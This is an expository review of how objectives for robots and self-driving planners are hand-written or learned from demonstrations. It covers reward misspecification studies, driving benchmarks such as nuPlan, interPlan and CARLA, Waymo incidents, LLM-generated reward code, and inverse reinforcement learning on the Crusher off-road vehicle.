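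The rewards of two participants, P25 and P23, show what went wrong.

| State | True metric | P25's reward | P23's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

P25's numbers look reasonable as a ranking. Being fed and not thirsty is best, being hungry and thirsty is worst, and P25 explained that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. Yet the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for ever. A rough calculation for the 4 × 4 grid, with food and water nine steps apart, shows why:

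1. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but usually not thirsty, which earns 0.3 per step. Even if thirst returns in one step out of ten and costs 1 each time, the average is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step.
2. An agent that sets off for the food earns 0.3 per step as long as it doesn't get thirsty. The chance that it gets there in time to eat is 0.9⁹, or 39%. Otherwise it has to turn back, losing 1 per step.
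3. If it does arrive, it can eat for about ten steps before it is thirsty again. Nine of these earn 1 and the last earns −0.35, for a total of 8.65.
4. It then walks nine steps back, hungry and thirsty, and loses 9 points. That wipes out everything it earned by eating.

This lucky trip earns 2.7 + 8.65 − 9 + 0.3 = 2.65 points in 29 steps, counting the walk out and the first drink on the agent's return. Standing at the water for 29 steps would have earned about 4.9. Since even a successful trip earns less than staying, and most trips fail, the agent should never leave. When food and water are only three steps apart, the agent loses far fewer points walking back, and the two options earn much closer totals. The problem can't arise under the true metric, because an agent that only drinks scores 0.

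Whether P23's reward is right depends on the layout. By the same kind of calculation, shuttling earns about 0.6 per step if the corners are three steps apart but only about 0.4 if they are nine steps apart, while staying at the water earns a little under 0.5 in both cases. The reward would have looked fine in any test with adjacent corners.

According to Booth and colleagues, the main cause of such errors was that people judged how good each state was and forgot that the agent adds up the rewards. In the transcripts, 83% of participants judged states this way, and only 30% mentioned accumulation. One participant, P23, noticed the problem but did not avoid it, remarking that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go" but giving that state a reward of 0.5.

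Almost all participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the true metric alone. This fits the trial and error that Knox and colleagues found in driving research.

Booth and colleagues checked separately for overfitting to an algorithm. They could assess 22 participants, who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in easy layouts. They retrained agents on all of their rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), at least one algorithm achieved at least 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 episodes with a reward the participant had tried and rejected than with the submitted one. One participant rejected a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN in favour of one that scored about 1,000.

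That figure is weaker evidence than the layout results. It covers only the second half of the definition, since it doesn't show whether the submitted reward was better with the participant's own algorithm. Some participants may have chosen a poor reward. A reward also counted as overfit if it lost with even one of the three algorithms.

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only one small task whose true metric everybody knew, so it is hard to say what the percentages would be for a real robot. An engineer with more than an hour might catch more mistakes, but a reward with 14 terms can go wrong in more ways than one with four numbers, and there is often no agreed measure, like the count of fed steps, to check it against. The number of experts who missed the hardest layout also supports treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, which is the idea behind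 inverse reward design.

### Driving planners in unusual traffic

Self-driving planners face a wider range of situations than any grid world, and one hand-written planner, PDM-Closed, has been through an unusual number of tests. It won a 2023 competition on nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real drives. At each moment it generates 15 candidate trajectories along its lane, simulates them and carries out the one with the best score. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, give its objective as

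score = collision × drivable area × minimum progress × (weighted sum of the rest)

The remaining terms are time to collision, driving direction, speed, progress and comfort. A bad enough result on any of the three factors in front of them lowers the whole score. PDM-Closed's objective is modelled on nuPlan's own scoring, so it matches the test unusually well.

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder test called interPlan. It changes nuPlan scenes by adding obstacles, crashed cars or jaywalkers, or by moving the destination so that the car has to change lanes. The test has 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight types. PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 in common scenarios but only 42 on interPlan.

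| Situation | PDM-Closed's score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezing past a parked vehicle | 74 | Could shift sideways within its lane |
| Changing lanes (three traffic densities) | 62 each | Drove safely but never reached the right lane |
| Jaywalkers | 48 | Looked only two seconds ahead |
| Construction zone | 18 | Usually got stuck |
| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 9 | Passed one parked car out of ten |
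| Accident site | 0 | Stopped behind the crashed cars |

Most of this is a failure to find good trajectories, so it is little evidence about the objective. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so its 15 candidates never include a way round a crash. *SAH-Drive* (2025) describes the same behaviour at construction and accident sites. But the objective was wrong in places too. Hallgarten and colleagues switched off the penalty for driving on the wrong side of the road in the overtaking and accident scenarios, because the car had to go there to get past. PDM-Closed's own objective has no such exception, so its fixed penalty, which is right on nearly every street, is wrong when the road is blocked.

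Ghosh and colleagues changed both the candidates and the objective. Their planner, RAD, can change lanes and look for new routes at every step. They also added a term for distance to the destination and made RAD relax the penalties for direction and drivable area when the way is blocked. RAD scored 72 on interPlan. In a separate set of interPlan scenarios, it scored 84 with only the new manoeuvres, 90 with the distance term as well, and 93 with the relaxed penalties. They don't give PDM-Closed's score on that set, but if it was close to 42, most of the improvement came from better candidates and the rest from the better objective.

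The jaywalkers are a less clear case. A much simpler planner that only follows its lane and keeps its distance scored 66, against PDM-Closed's 48. In two scenarios, by the time the pedestrian came within PDM-Closed's two-second horizon, it was too late to avoid a collision. In another, it avoided a collision by swerving round the pedestrians at high speed when it could have stopped. Its objective evidently did not penalise frightening people enough to make stopping the better choice.

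Rare scenarios are hard for learned planners too, and none of the five that Hallgarten and colleagues tested scored above 25. Learned planners have since caught up with PDM-Closed on the 80 scenarios, but not on the full interPlan set. In *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026), the best learned planner scored 46 on the 80 scenarios, against 42 for PDM-Closed. On the full set, PDM-Closed scored 70 and the best learned planner scored 62.

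A new environment can also mean the same roads with different drivers. In nuPlan, the surrounding cars normally follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced them with cars that imitate human driving, but left the planners unchanged. PDM-Closed lost one point in ordinary scenarios, but in hard ones it fell from 75 to 67, while a learned planner called PlanTF rose from 60 to 73. The new traffic may favour PlanTF, which also learned by imitating people, but PDM-Closed's fall suggests that some of its earlier success depended on predictable traffic. Not every change in traffic hurts it that much, though. When Nie and colleagues trained surrounding cars to cause trouble, PDM-Closed lost 1.25 points, the least of the seven planners they tested.

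A trained policy can have the same weakness even if its reward is sound. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained simulated cars among copies of themselves, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road and a reward for reaching the goal. The cars caused almost no collisions among their copies, but at least ten times as many among cars that followed nuPlan's distance-keeping rule. The gap remained after 100 billion steps of training, and adding reward terms for comfort and lane position made it larger. The policy had overfitted to its training partners. The collision penalty was still correct, because a collision is just as bad whoever is driving the other car, so rewriting the reward is an indirect way to fix the problem.

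### A power cut and a telephone pole

Companies seldom publish the objectives of robots in commercial use, so there is little field evidence. One well-documented failure involved a rule rather than an objective. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

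This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections in a day. They sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and later began giving its cars information about outages so they could proceed more decisively. Fortune (2025) notes that self-driving cars are generally programmed to stop when they cannot tell how to proceed. This is a sensible precaution for one car but becomes a problem when hundreds stop at once.

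The rule failed in much the same way as the rover's objective, which had no penalty for water. Asking for confirmation makes a decision safer but adds a wait, which was always short in small outages. Nobody had seen what the rule would do with a long queue. In its account, Waymo does not say how many cars were delayed or for how long.

An earlier incident involved something closer to an objective. ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* reports that in May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a telephone pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. The company recalled all 672 of its cars to update their software. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists the conditions for such a crash. The pole had to be within the road's boundaries and in the car's intended path, the map had to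 show no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and the software had to have given the pole a "low damage score".

A damage score works much like a weight, since it represents how bad it would be to hit something. But the report attributes the score to the car's perception system, so the planner may have weighed damage correctly but received the wrong score for a wooden pole. The Robot Report says that Waymo corrected both the score and the map, so we can't tell from the repair how much each contributed.

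## When do hand-written objectives generalise well?

Some hand-written objectives have worked in places where nobody tuned them, and the most detailed examples are again from driving. These results need careful interpretation because a trained policy no longer computes its reward. It can drive well in a city even if the reward would favour something dangerous there, or badly because the streets are unlike any in its training, even though the reward is right.

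### One policy, three benchmarks

The best evidence for hand-written objectives comes from Gigaflow, the simulator and training method in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. It trains by *self-play*, with copies of one policy controlling every road user, up to 150 in each simulated town. The towns are 128 distorted variants of eight synthetic maps. The cars cover 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs.

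The reward has ten terms. Reaching a waypoint adds 1, and a collision subtracts a weight plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second. The other eight cover leaving the road, harsh acceleration, alignment with the lane, position in the lane, speed, reversing, red lights and time. The simulator draws most of the weights at random for each car in each episode, with the collision weight anywhere from 0 to 3. The policy receives its own car's weights as input. Some cars are therefore cautious, some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic, and each has to drive among the others without receiving their weights.

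The researchers then tested the policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of them. Each earlier planner had been designed or trained for the benchmark it was tested on.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier planner |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, common scenarios | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| Waymax, built on Waymo's recordings | 99.2 | 94.3 at most |

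The first two scores are independent of the reward in that other people wrote them, and they conflict with each other. Running a red light lowers the CARLA score nearly as much as hitting a vehicle does, and doesn't lower the nuPlan score at all. But like the reward, all three scores mostly measure progress, collisions and staying on the road. The researchers wrote the Waymax formula themselves. The destination in each Waymax run also came from a recorded human drive, and Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) object in *CaRL* that this can reveal which lane the human chose.

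A test of realism is less closely related to the reward, because it compares simulated traffic with recordings of human traffic. The policy scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best model trained on human data and 0.72 for the recordings. The policy's score is less impressive than it sounds, since cars that never move score 0.50.

Red lights show how a policy can generalise further than its reward. The researchers capped red lights at 10 seconds in training, because discounting can make a long wait reduce the return by more than the penalty for running the light. The discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds. Suppose a car expects rewards worth 1 beyond the light, and the penalty for running it is 0.1. A 10-second wait reduces the value of those rewards by 0.03, so waiting gives the higher return. A 60-second wait reduces it by 0.18, so the car would get a higher return by running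 the light. Yet the trained cars also waited at benchmark lights that were much longer than those in training, probably because waiting had always given the higher return in training.

After training with random weights, somebody still has to choose the weights the car will drive with. For the run with over 3 million km between incidents, the researchers set the collision and off-road weights to their maximum for every car. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* objects that this approach merely moves the design effort from the reward to the range of weights. That is true, but it lets an owner who wants a different trade-off, like the nursery owner with the valuable bushes, change a weight without retraining the policy.

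### A similar reward and a much worse driver

Sisask and colleagues used nearly the same kind of reward as Gigaflow, also with random weights, but their cars scored about 30 on CARLA's test routes, while Gigaflow's scored 93. Part of the gap comes from the stop signs and red lights described earlier. But their cars also strayed from the route in 45% of scenarios and got stuck in 17%, neither of which the reward encouraged. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 57 or 630 years of driving, compared with 9,500. So much of the gap probably comes from the policy rather than the reward.

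Self-play can also hide a gap in the objective. The Tartu researchers staged 63 encounters in which one car was on a main road and the other faced a give-way line. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the line from the cars, the cars behaved differently in only one encounter. The reward doesn't cover who should give way, so copies of one policy can settle on any convention that prevents crashes, while human drivers would expect the car at the line to give way. The researchers would like to reward giving way, but haven't found a general way to compute whether a car has done so.

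More varied training helps a great deal, even when the reward stays the same. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), simulated cars trained without human data scored 0.30 with 10 training maps, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.89 with 50,000, in traffic that followed a distance-keeping rule. Their at-fault collision rate fell from 43% to 4%. Varying how the vehicle responds to its controls also matters. Sisask and colleagues varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% in training, and without this variation their cars made no meaningful progress in the CARLA simulator.

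The variety can come from sources other than self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car in the same mixed traffic and found no consistent advantage over six evaluations. Some retraining may still be needed even with variety. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy by self-play on the new city's map. This works only if engineers can state a suitable reward before they have any recordings of people driving there. An advantage of writing the reward by hand is that it doesn't require those recordings.

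### Paying only for progress

Jaeger and colleagues went further than Gigaflow's designers and reduced the reward to a single source of points. In each step the car receives

reward = c × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

where c is the percentage of the route it has just completed. Each factor p is between 0 and 1 and falls below 1 when the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit. A serious infraction ends the run, so the car loses all the progress it could still have made. T is an extra penalty of 1 for a collision or a red light, and 0 otherwise. Since a route holds only 100 points, no loophole can yield an endless supply of reward.

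This was compared with the reward from Roach, a 2021 planner, which adds up terms for the "right" speed, position and direction. Hand-written rules compute the right values, including a speed of zero at a red light. Some cars learned to wait at green lights because they would be rewarded for standing still during the next red light.

The simpler reward wasn't better in every setting. The driving scores below are out of 100 and averaged over five training runs. Batch size is the number of samples used for each policy update.

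| Batch size | Roach's reward | Route-completion reward |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 34 | 21 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 38 |

A team with a small batch would have concluded that driving needs a complicated reward. Booth and colleagues described this kind of overfitting to an algorithm, which here affected the choice between two styles of reward. With larger batches and 300 million samples, the new planner reached 64. A rule-based planner still did better, at 73, but it had advance information about which hazard was coming.

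Jaeger and colleagues then used the same reward in nuPlan, adding a small bonus for every moment the car survived. A nuPlan run always lasts 15 seconds, so without the bonus, a car that finished early had no more reward to gain and no reason to avoid a crash. The retrained policy scored 90.6 in reactive traffic, compared with 82.7 for the best earlier learned planner they tested. This is evidence that the objective generalised to a different simulator, but weaker evidence that it generalises to new places, because both benchmarks allow training on the test towns and the researchers tried no others.

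The reward also fails one of the checks by Knox and colleagues. If we leave out discounting and softer penalties, a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car scores 0, so driving would beat parking even if every trip ended in a crash. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that a beginner would still set off, but Knox and colleagues wanted such leniency to be temporary. CARLA's driving score can't reveal the problem because it multiplies route completion by a penalty factor, which also ranks the crash above the parked car. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately gave the reward and the score the same optimum. That is good design if the score is what people want, but a high score is little evidence that it is.

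### A planner that still computes its objective

PDM-Closed, the hand-written planner from 2023, scores its 15 candidate trajectories while it drives, so new situations test its objective directly. It scores 92 in nuPlan's common scenarios, still higher than Jaeger and colleagues' policy and within two points of Gigaflow. It was weak in rare scenarios mostly because it lacked good candidates to choose from.

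*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* confirms this on a larger scale, using 1,000 random scenes from Waymo's recordings and 1,000 chosen for difficult interactions. The researchers also tested the self-play policy described earlier, whose reward has only three terms. They then built a hybrid that normally follows PDM-Closed. If all 15 of PDM-Closed's candidates would crash, leave the road or make no progress, the hybrid simulates the trained policy's most promising actions and scores those instead.

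| Planner | Random scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 64 | 24 |
| Trained policy | 58 | 45 |
| Hybrid | 69 | 57 |

The hybrid's gains suggest that the written rules often correctly rated a set of candidates as bad even when PDM-Closed had no better ones. However, the figures probably overstate the hybrid's performance, because the hybrid scores the trained policy's actions with the benchmark's own formula.

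### Two hands, three tasks, four terms

Manipulation offers a different test, which is whether one reward can serve several tasks. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Data Generation via Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot with two many-fingered hands to lift a box, to pick up and place several objects, and to put an object in a drawer. They used four terms with the same scaling factors throughout:

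1. The hand approaches a preset pose beside the object.
2. The fingertips close in on the object's centre.
3. The object moves towards its goal. Until it has risen past a set height, this term rewards only height, so that the robot can't score by pushing the object across the table.
4. The arm returns to its resting position when the job is done.

The success rates were comparable to those of rewards tuned for each task, and higher than those of a reward for following a reference path. So the objective generalised, but only across three tasks that its designers had in mind, and a person still had to supply the hand poses and goals for each.

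To move to real robots, the researchers varied the objects' starting positions and physical properties in training, then recorded the trained policies with 100 objects under varied colours, lighting and camera angles. A second network learned to imitate the recordings and ran on a real robot without further training. That network never saw the reward, so its success shows only that the behaviour transferred. A reward term that would be impossible to measure in a kitchen is not a problem with this method, because the robot doesn't need to measure it.

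### Which ingredients matter

| Objective | Positive and negative terms | Variety in training | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* | Ten | Maps, vehicles, drivers, traffic lights | Yes |
| Jaeger and colleagues | One source of reward, plus penalties | Seven types of hazard | No |
| PDM-Closed | Three factors times a weighted sum | No training | No |
| Li and colleagues | Four | Objects, positions, physics | No |

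A hand-written objective doesn't need a short list of terms to generalise well, since Gigaflow's reward has ten. Random weights aren't essential either, nor are they enough, since the cars in Tartu had them and still drove badly. Varied training helps every trained policy, but a policy trained on a wrong reward in 50,000 towns will reliably pursue the wrong goal in all of them.

In all four, the main outcomes are easy to measure, at least in simulation. A program can compute whether a car has hit something or whether an object is in the drawer, and the answer means much the same everywhere. It can't so easily compute whether a passenger was frightened or a driver gave way politely. The successes therefore show that hand-written objectives don't have to be brittle, but they come from the part of each task where an objective is easiest to write.

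### Reward code written by language models

If writing reward functions is mostly trial and error, a program can automate it. Eureka, a 2023 system, has a language model write several reward functions for a task as code. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each one in simulation, and the system measures how well the policies do the task. The language model then receives the results for the best reward function and writes a new batch.

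Later work has made the loop more dependable. In the count of faulty rewards cited earlier, the newer method URDP produced roughly half as many rewards that taught the robot nothing as Eureka did, and roughly half as many that the robot could collect while failing. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) names two other methods, CoRe and GRAPE, that check reward code by combining it with other judgments of the robot's behaviour.

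None of this removes the cause of reward overfitting. The loop keeps whichever reward does best with one algorithm in one simulator, and a larger search has more chances to find a reward that suits only those. The grid-world study by Booth and colleagues was in effect an exhaustive search of this kind, and its rankings barely carried over from one discount factor to another. Those rankings involved no human judgment, so a program relying on them would have chosen rewards as poorly as a person would.

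Automation does make the remedy easier to apply. Booth's participants had time for only a few rewards each. A program could test 16 candidate rewards with three algorithms in ten layouts, for a total of 480 training runs, and keep the reward that did best overall. It could also repeat the search whenever engineers changed the algorithm.

But a person still has to write the program's measure of success. For the rover, that measure might be reaching the far side of the field quickly and without damage. If the simulated fields contain no ponds, a reward that ignores water will score as well as one that penalises it, however many candidates the language model writes.

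## How does a robot learn an objective from demonstrations, and does it beat hand tuning?

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an objective from demonstrations, such as an expert's drives with the rover. It looks for an objective that makes those drives optimal or nearly optimal. The robot then uses that objective to plan in places where nobody has driven.

Copying the driver's actions would be simpler than learning a cost function. ALVINN, an early self-driving system, did this with a neural network that turned an image of the road into a steering angle. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell explain in *Learning to Search* that a network that picks one action at a time has to work out the long-term consequences from the current image alone, and that small errors in single actions can add up to a route that never reaches the goal. With a learned cost function, the planner works out the long-term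 consequences.

### From a drive to an inequality

If the demonstrated path is the best one, no alternative between the same two points can cost less:

cost(demonstrated path) ≤ cost(any alternative)

Suppose an expert drives the rover straight across the first test field, over 10 m of grass and 2 m of bush, instead of taking the 16 m detour. Then 10 + 2w ≤ 16, so the weight w is at most 3. In the second field, with 4 m of bush, the expert takes the detour. Then 16 ≤ 10 + 4w, so w is at least 1.5. The tests led to the same limits, but they require an engineer to guess a weight and see what the rover does. A demonstration gives the limit directly, and a program can search for weights that satisfy it.

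On real terrain there are countless alternative paths, and each adds an inequality. Silver and colleagues point out that only the lowest-cost alternative needs checking, because if the demonstrated path costs no more than that one, it costs no more than any other. The robot's own planner can find this lowest-cost alternative.

The inequalities don't determine a single set of weights. They all hold if every weight is zero, because every path then has zero cost. Many useful sets of weights also fit the same drives, so a learning method needs a rule for choosing among them.

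### The maximum-margin method

One rule requires the demonstrated path to score better than each alternative by a margin, which is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. The method then picks the smallest weights that meet this requirement, because otherwise it could double every difference in score just by doubling every weight.

Let g be the rover's cost per metre of grass and b its cost per metre of bush, and require a lead of at least 1 in both fields:

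6g − 2b ≥ 1

4b − 6g ≥ 1

The smallest weights that satisfy both are g = 0.5 and b = 1. A metre of bush then counts as much as two metres of grass, so w = 2.

A weighted sum of features couldn't express every preference that Crusher, the off-road vehicle, needed. Ratliff and colleagues therefore developed LEARCH (short for "learning to search"), which also handles nonlinear cost functions:

1. Start with the same cost everywhere.
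2. For each demonstration, plan the cheapest path between the same endpoints. During training, make ground away from the demonstrated path artificially cheap, so that the demonstrated path has to win with a handicap.
3. Mark the terrain on the planned path "raise" and the terrain on the demonstrated path "lower". Terrain that is on both cancels out.
4. Fit a simple function that predicts these marks from the terrain's features.
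5. Multiply the cost function by the exponential of that function, which keeps all costs positive.
6. Repeat with the new costs.

Because step 4 works with features and not with locations, a correction made at one bush applies to every similar bush.

### The maximum-entropy method

A different rule treats the driver as somewhat random. The probability of a path τ is

P(τ) = exp(−cost(τ)) / Σ exp(−cost(τ′))

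where the sum runs over all the paths τ′ the driver could have taken. The cheapest path is the most likely, and a path that costs 1 more is about 2.7 times less likely. The method picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. To improve a weight, it compares how much of a feature the driver's path contained with the average amount over all paths, each counted by its probability:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − η × (demonstrated φᵢ − expected φᵢ)

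Here η is the step size. For a reward, the minus sign before η becomes a plus, because a feature that drivers seek out should add more to a reward or less to a cost.

Suppose the rover starts with w = 4, grass stays at 1, η is 0.5, and the expert drives straight across the first field.

1. The straight path costs 10 + 2 × 4 = 18 and the detour costs 16.
2. The probability of the straight path is e⁻¹⁸ / (e⁻¹⁸ + e⁻¹⁶), or about 0.12.
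3. The expected amount of bush is 0.12 × 2 m, or about 0.24 m. The expert drove through 2 m.
4. The new weight is 4 − 0.5 × (2 − 0.24), or about 3.12.

The straight path now has a probability of 44%. A second update takes w to about 2.56, below the tie at 3, so the rover takes the straight path. A maximum-margin update without the handicap would have compared the expert's 2 m of bush with the 0 m on the planner's single best path, not with an average over paths.

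With only this demonstration, w would keep falling, because a lower weight always makes the straight path more probable. The expert's detour in the second field pushes w up, and the two effects balance at about w = 2.13. Neither method has data on what the owners want in the earlier field with 2 m of bush and a 14 m detour, where the paths tie at w = 2. The maximum-margin rover scores the two paths equally there, while the maximum-entropy rover takes the detour by a margin of 0.26.

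Adding up all possible paths is usually impractical, so programs approximate the sum. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, summed over the roughly 4,000 candidate paths that their planner generated in each planning cycle. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) also sums over a finite set, and counts the candidate closest to the driver's actual motion as the driver's choice.

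### When the driver makes mistakes

Both methods tolerate some error. The maximum-margin method can violate an inequality with a penalty, and the maximum-entropy method gives even poor paths some probability. Silver and colleagues still found that Crusher's drivers could mislead LEARCH.

People often take a slightly longer route than necessary over uniform ground. If an expert drives 17 m over grass where 16 m would do, the algorithm needs a penalty g per metre of grass such that 17g ≤ 16g, which is impossible for any positive g. It keeps lowering g, which spoils what it learned from other drives. To prevent this, Silver and colleagues gave the "raise" marks the same total weight as the "lower" marks, so that they cancel out in a case like this.

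Drivers also pass a little too close to trees. To smooth out such errors, LEARCH can replace the demonstrated path with the lowest-cost path inside a narrow corridor around it. In one example, this tripled the learned cost of trees. A corridor that was too wide made the results worse because it removed real preferences along with the errors.

A harder problem is that a recording contains what the expert did, not what the expert planned. Suppose a driver heads straight for the goal, discovers a dead end and turns back. In the moments before the discovery, the recorded route looks like a detour for no reason. Silver and colleagues filter out such moments in three steps:

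1. Learn a cost function from that one drive, using a more flexible function than the final one will be.
2. Measure how badly each moment still violates its inequality.
3. Drop the moments that are statistical outliers, and train the final cost function on the rest.

If even an overly flexible function can't fit a moment in the demonstration, the demonstration is probably flawed there. In a test on one drive, filtering out such moments removed about 10% of the data. The learned function then matched the remaining 90% better, and it also did slightly better on separate drives.

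However, the filter can remove good evidence. Suppose the expert drives 16 m round a pond when the direct route has 10 m of grass and 2 m of water. The rover's function has no feature for water, so it gives the direct route a cost of only 10, and the expert's drive looks like a mistake. The filter may then discard the only drive that shows the owners dislike ponds. Silver and colleagues recommend that an engineer review the discarded moments, since some may reveal a missing feature.

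### Crusher's maps

Silver and colleagues object to hand tuning partly because of the labour it takes. The engineer has to know the perception and planning software in detail, and run the robot or a simulation to judge each change. Whenever someone adds or alters a feature, the tuning starts again, whereas a program can reprocess recorded demonstrations without new driving. They also object that no theory explains why a hand-tuned function works, whether it will work elsewhere, or how much better it could be.

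Silver and colleagues first tested learned cost functions on maps made from satellite and aerial data before a drive. Engineers made one map by hand, sorting the terrain into classes with a trained classifier and choosing a cost for each class. LEARCH learned the other from example routes that an expert drew on the images. At a site of about 60 km², they compared both maps with routes drawn by a team member who hadn't worked on either. The *validation loss*, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far planned routes departed from the drawn ones, was 23% lower for the learned map. Silver and colleagues call this better generalisation. The learned map generalised to new routes and another person's judgment, but it came from imagery of the same site.

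A timed contest on a 2 km² site helps to explain the difference.

| Method | Expert's time | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Classes and costs by hand | 60 minutes | 0.56 |
| Same classes, learned costs | not given | 0.52 |
| All features, learned costs | 12 minutes | 0.43 |

Learning better costs for the same five inputs accounted for 0.04 of the 0.13 improvement. The other 0.09 came from using all the features instead of grouping them into classes, as an engineer tuning by hand would almost have to do.

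Crusher then drove two courses at different sites, once with each map.

| Course | Map | Distance | Average speed | Total cost | Highest cost at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | 6.63 km | 2.59 m/s | 11,108 | 24 |
| 1 | Hand-made | 6.49 km | 2.38 m/s | 14,385 | 265 |
| 2 | Learned | 6.01 km | 2.32 m/s | 17,942 | 100 |
| 2 | Hand-made | 5.81 km | 2.23 m/s | 21,220 | 518 |
| 2 | None | 6.19 km | 1.65 m/s | 26,693 | 225 |

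With the learned map, the vehicle drove slightly further but over better ground, and its total cost was 23% lower on one course and 15% lower on the other. The vehicle's onboard perception system calculated these costs using a function that, at the time, was written and tuned by hand, so the scoring is unlikely to have favoured the learned map. But the totals measure safety only as well as that function did, and Silver and colleagues defend it by citing its good record in earlier trials. The difference in average cost was statistically significant at the 5% level if each leg between waypoints counts as an independent trial, which is a generous assumption for legs of a single run.

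### Crusher's onboard costs

The onboard function was a much stronger baseline. Engineers had worked on it for more than three years, and their records list 145 changes to its structure and over 300 to its parameters. Silver and colleagues estimate that this took hundreds of hours. For the learned versions, three operators drove Crusher about 3 km in total by remote control, which took a few hours.

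Silver and colleagues could no longer use cost as the measure, because they were testing the cost function itself. Instead, they recorded speed, wear and the number of emergency stops for safety over 295 trials per function, covering more than 150 km in all.

| Cost function | Emergency stops | Average commanded speed | Motor current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | about 8 | 3.24 m/s | 7.53 A |
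| Learned with the long-range planner | about 16 | 3.34 m/s | 7.11 A |
| Learned with the short-range planner | about 10 | 3.28 m/s | 7.35 A |
| The same, with adjusted demonstrations | about 9 | 3.39 m/s | 7.02 A |

The version with twice as many stops had learned its costs using Crusher's long-range planner, which ignores how sharply the vehicle can turn. In training, even a modest obstacle cost was therefore enough to send the planned path round a tree. The short-range planner, which steers the vehicle, has to swerve widely over other ground to avoid the tree, and will do so only if the tree's cost is higher. The learned cost had overfitted to the long-range planner, much as a hand-written reward can overfit to a learning algorithm.

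The best learned version replaced each demonstration with a similar manoeuvre that the short-range planner could perform. It drove faster than the hand-tuned version, backed up less and used less current. The two made about the same number of stops, but eight against nine is too few to show that they were equally safe. Still, a few hours of demonstration roughly matched three years of tuning. Learning beat hand tuning more clearly on the satellite maps, on which engineers had typically spent a day or two.

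### Learned and hand-tuned costs for cars

Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012) extended the approach to driving style in *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*. In simulation and on a real vehicle, it performed better than hand tuning and took less of the experts' time.

The largest early comparison used a golf cart on the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, England. For *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) collected over 25,000 short trajectories from 13 drivers in a year. They used the maximum-entropy method to train a neural network that turns laser measurements into a cost map. They compared it with the hand-designed map their vehicles were using at the time, which marked ground with large height differences as an obstacle and unmeasured ground as impassable.

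Wulfmeier and colleagues set a cost limit for the learned maps that was strict enough to reject every path in a set of artificial collisions, as the hand-designed map already did. They then counted how many safely driven paths each map also rejected.

| Cost map | Correct sensor alignment | One sensor tilted by 1° |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 44% | 97% |
| Best learned map | 21% | 53% |

The tilt made distant flat ground look uneven, so the hand-designed map filled with obstacles that didn't exist. The learned map still worked, though poorly. But the network was apparently trained on data with the same tilt, while nobody retuned the hand-designed map. The result therefore shows that learning can compensate for a constant fault, but not that a cost map trained earlier would still work after a sudden knock to the sensor. The choice of network also mattered, since even with correct alignment,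 two other designs rejected 47% and 100% of the safe paths and so did worse than the hand-designed map.

Rosbach and colleagues used a reward that was a weighted sum of 12 hand-made features, and learned only the weights. Starting from an expert's weights, their program learned new ones that brought the planned path 22% closer to a human driver's on straight roads and 4% closer on curvy ones. Even these modest gains overstate the advantage of learning, because the expert had tuned one reward for general driving while the program learned separate rewards for straight and curvy roads. The program was also trained to maximise closeness to human driving, the same measure used to compare the results. An expert who was aiming for something else, such as a smoother ride than people usually give, would score worse even with better weights.

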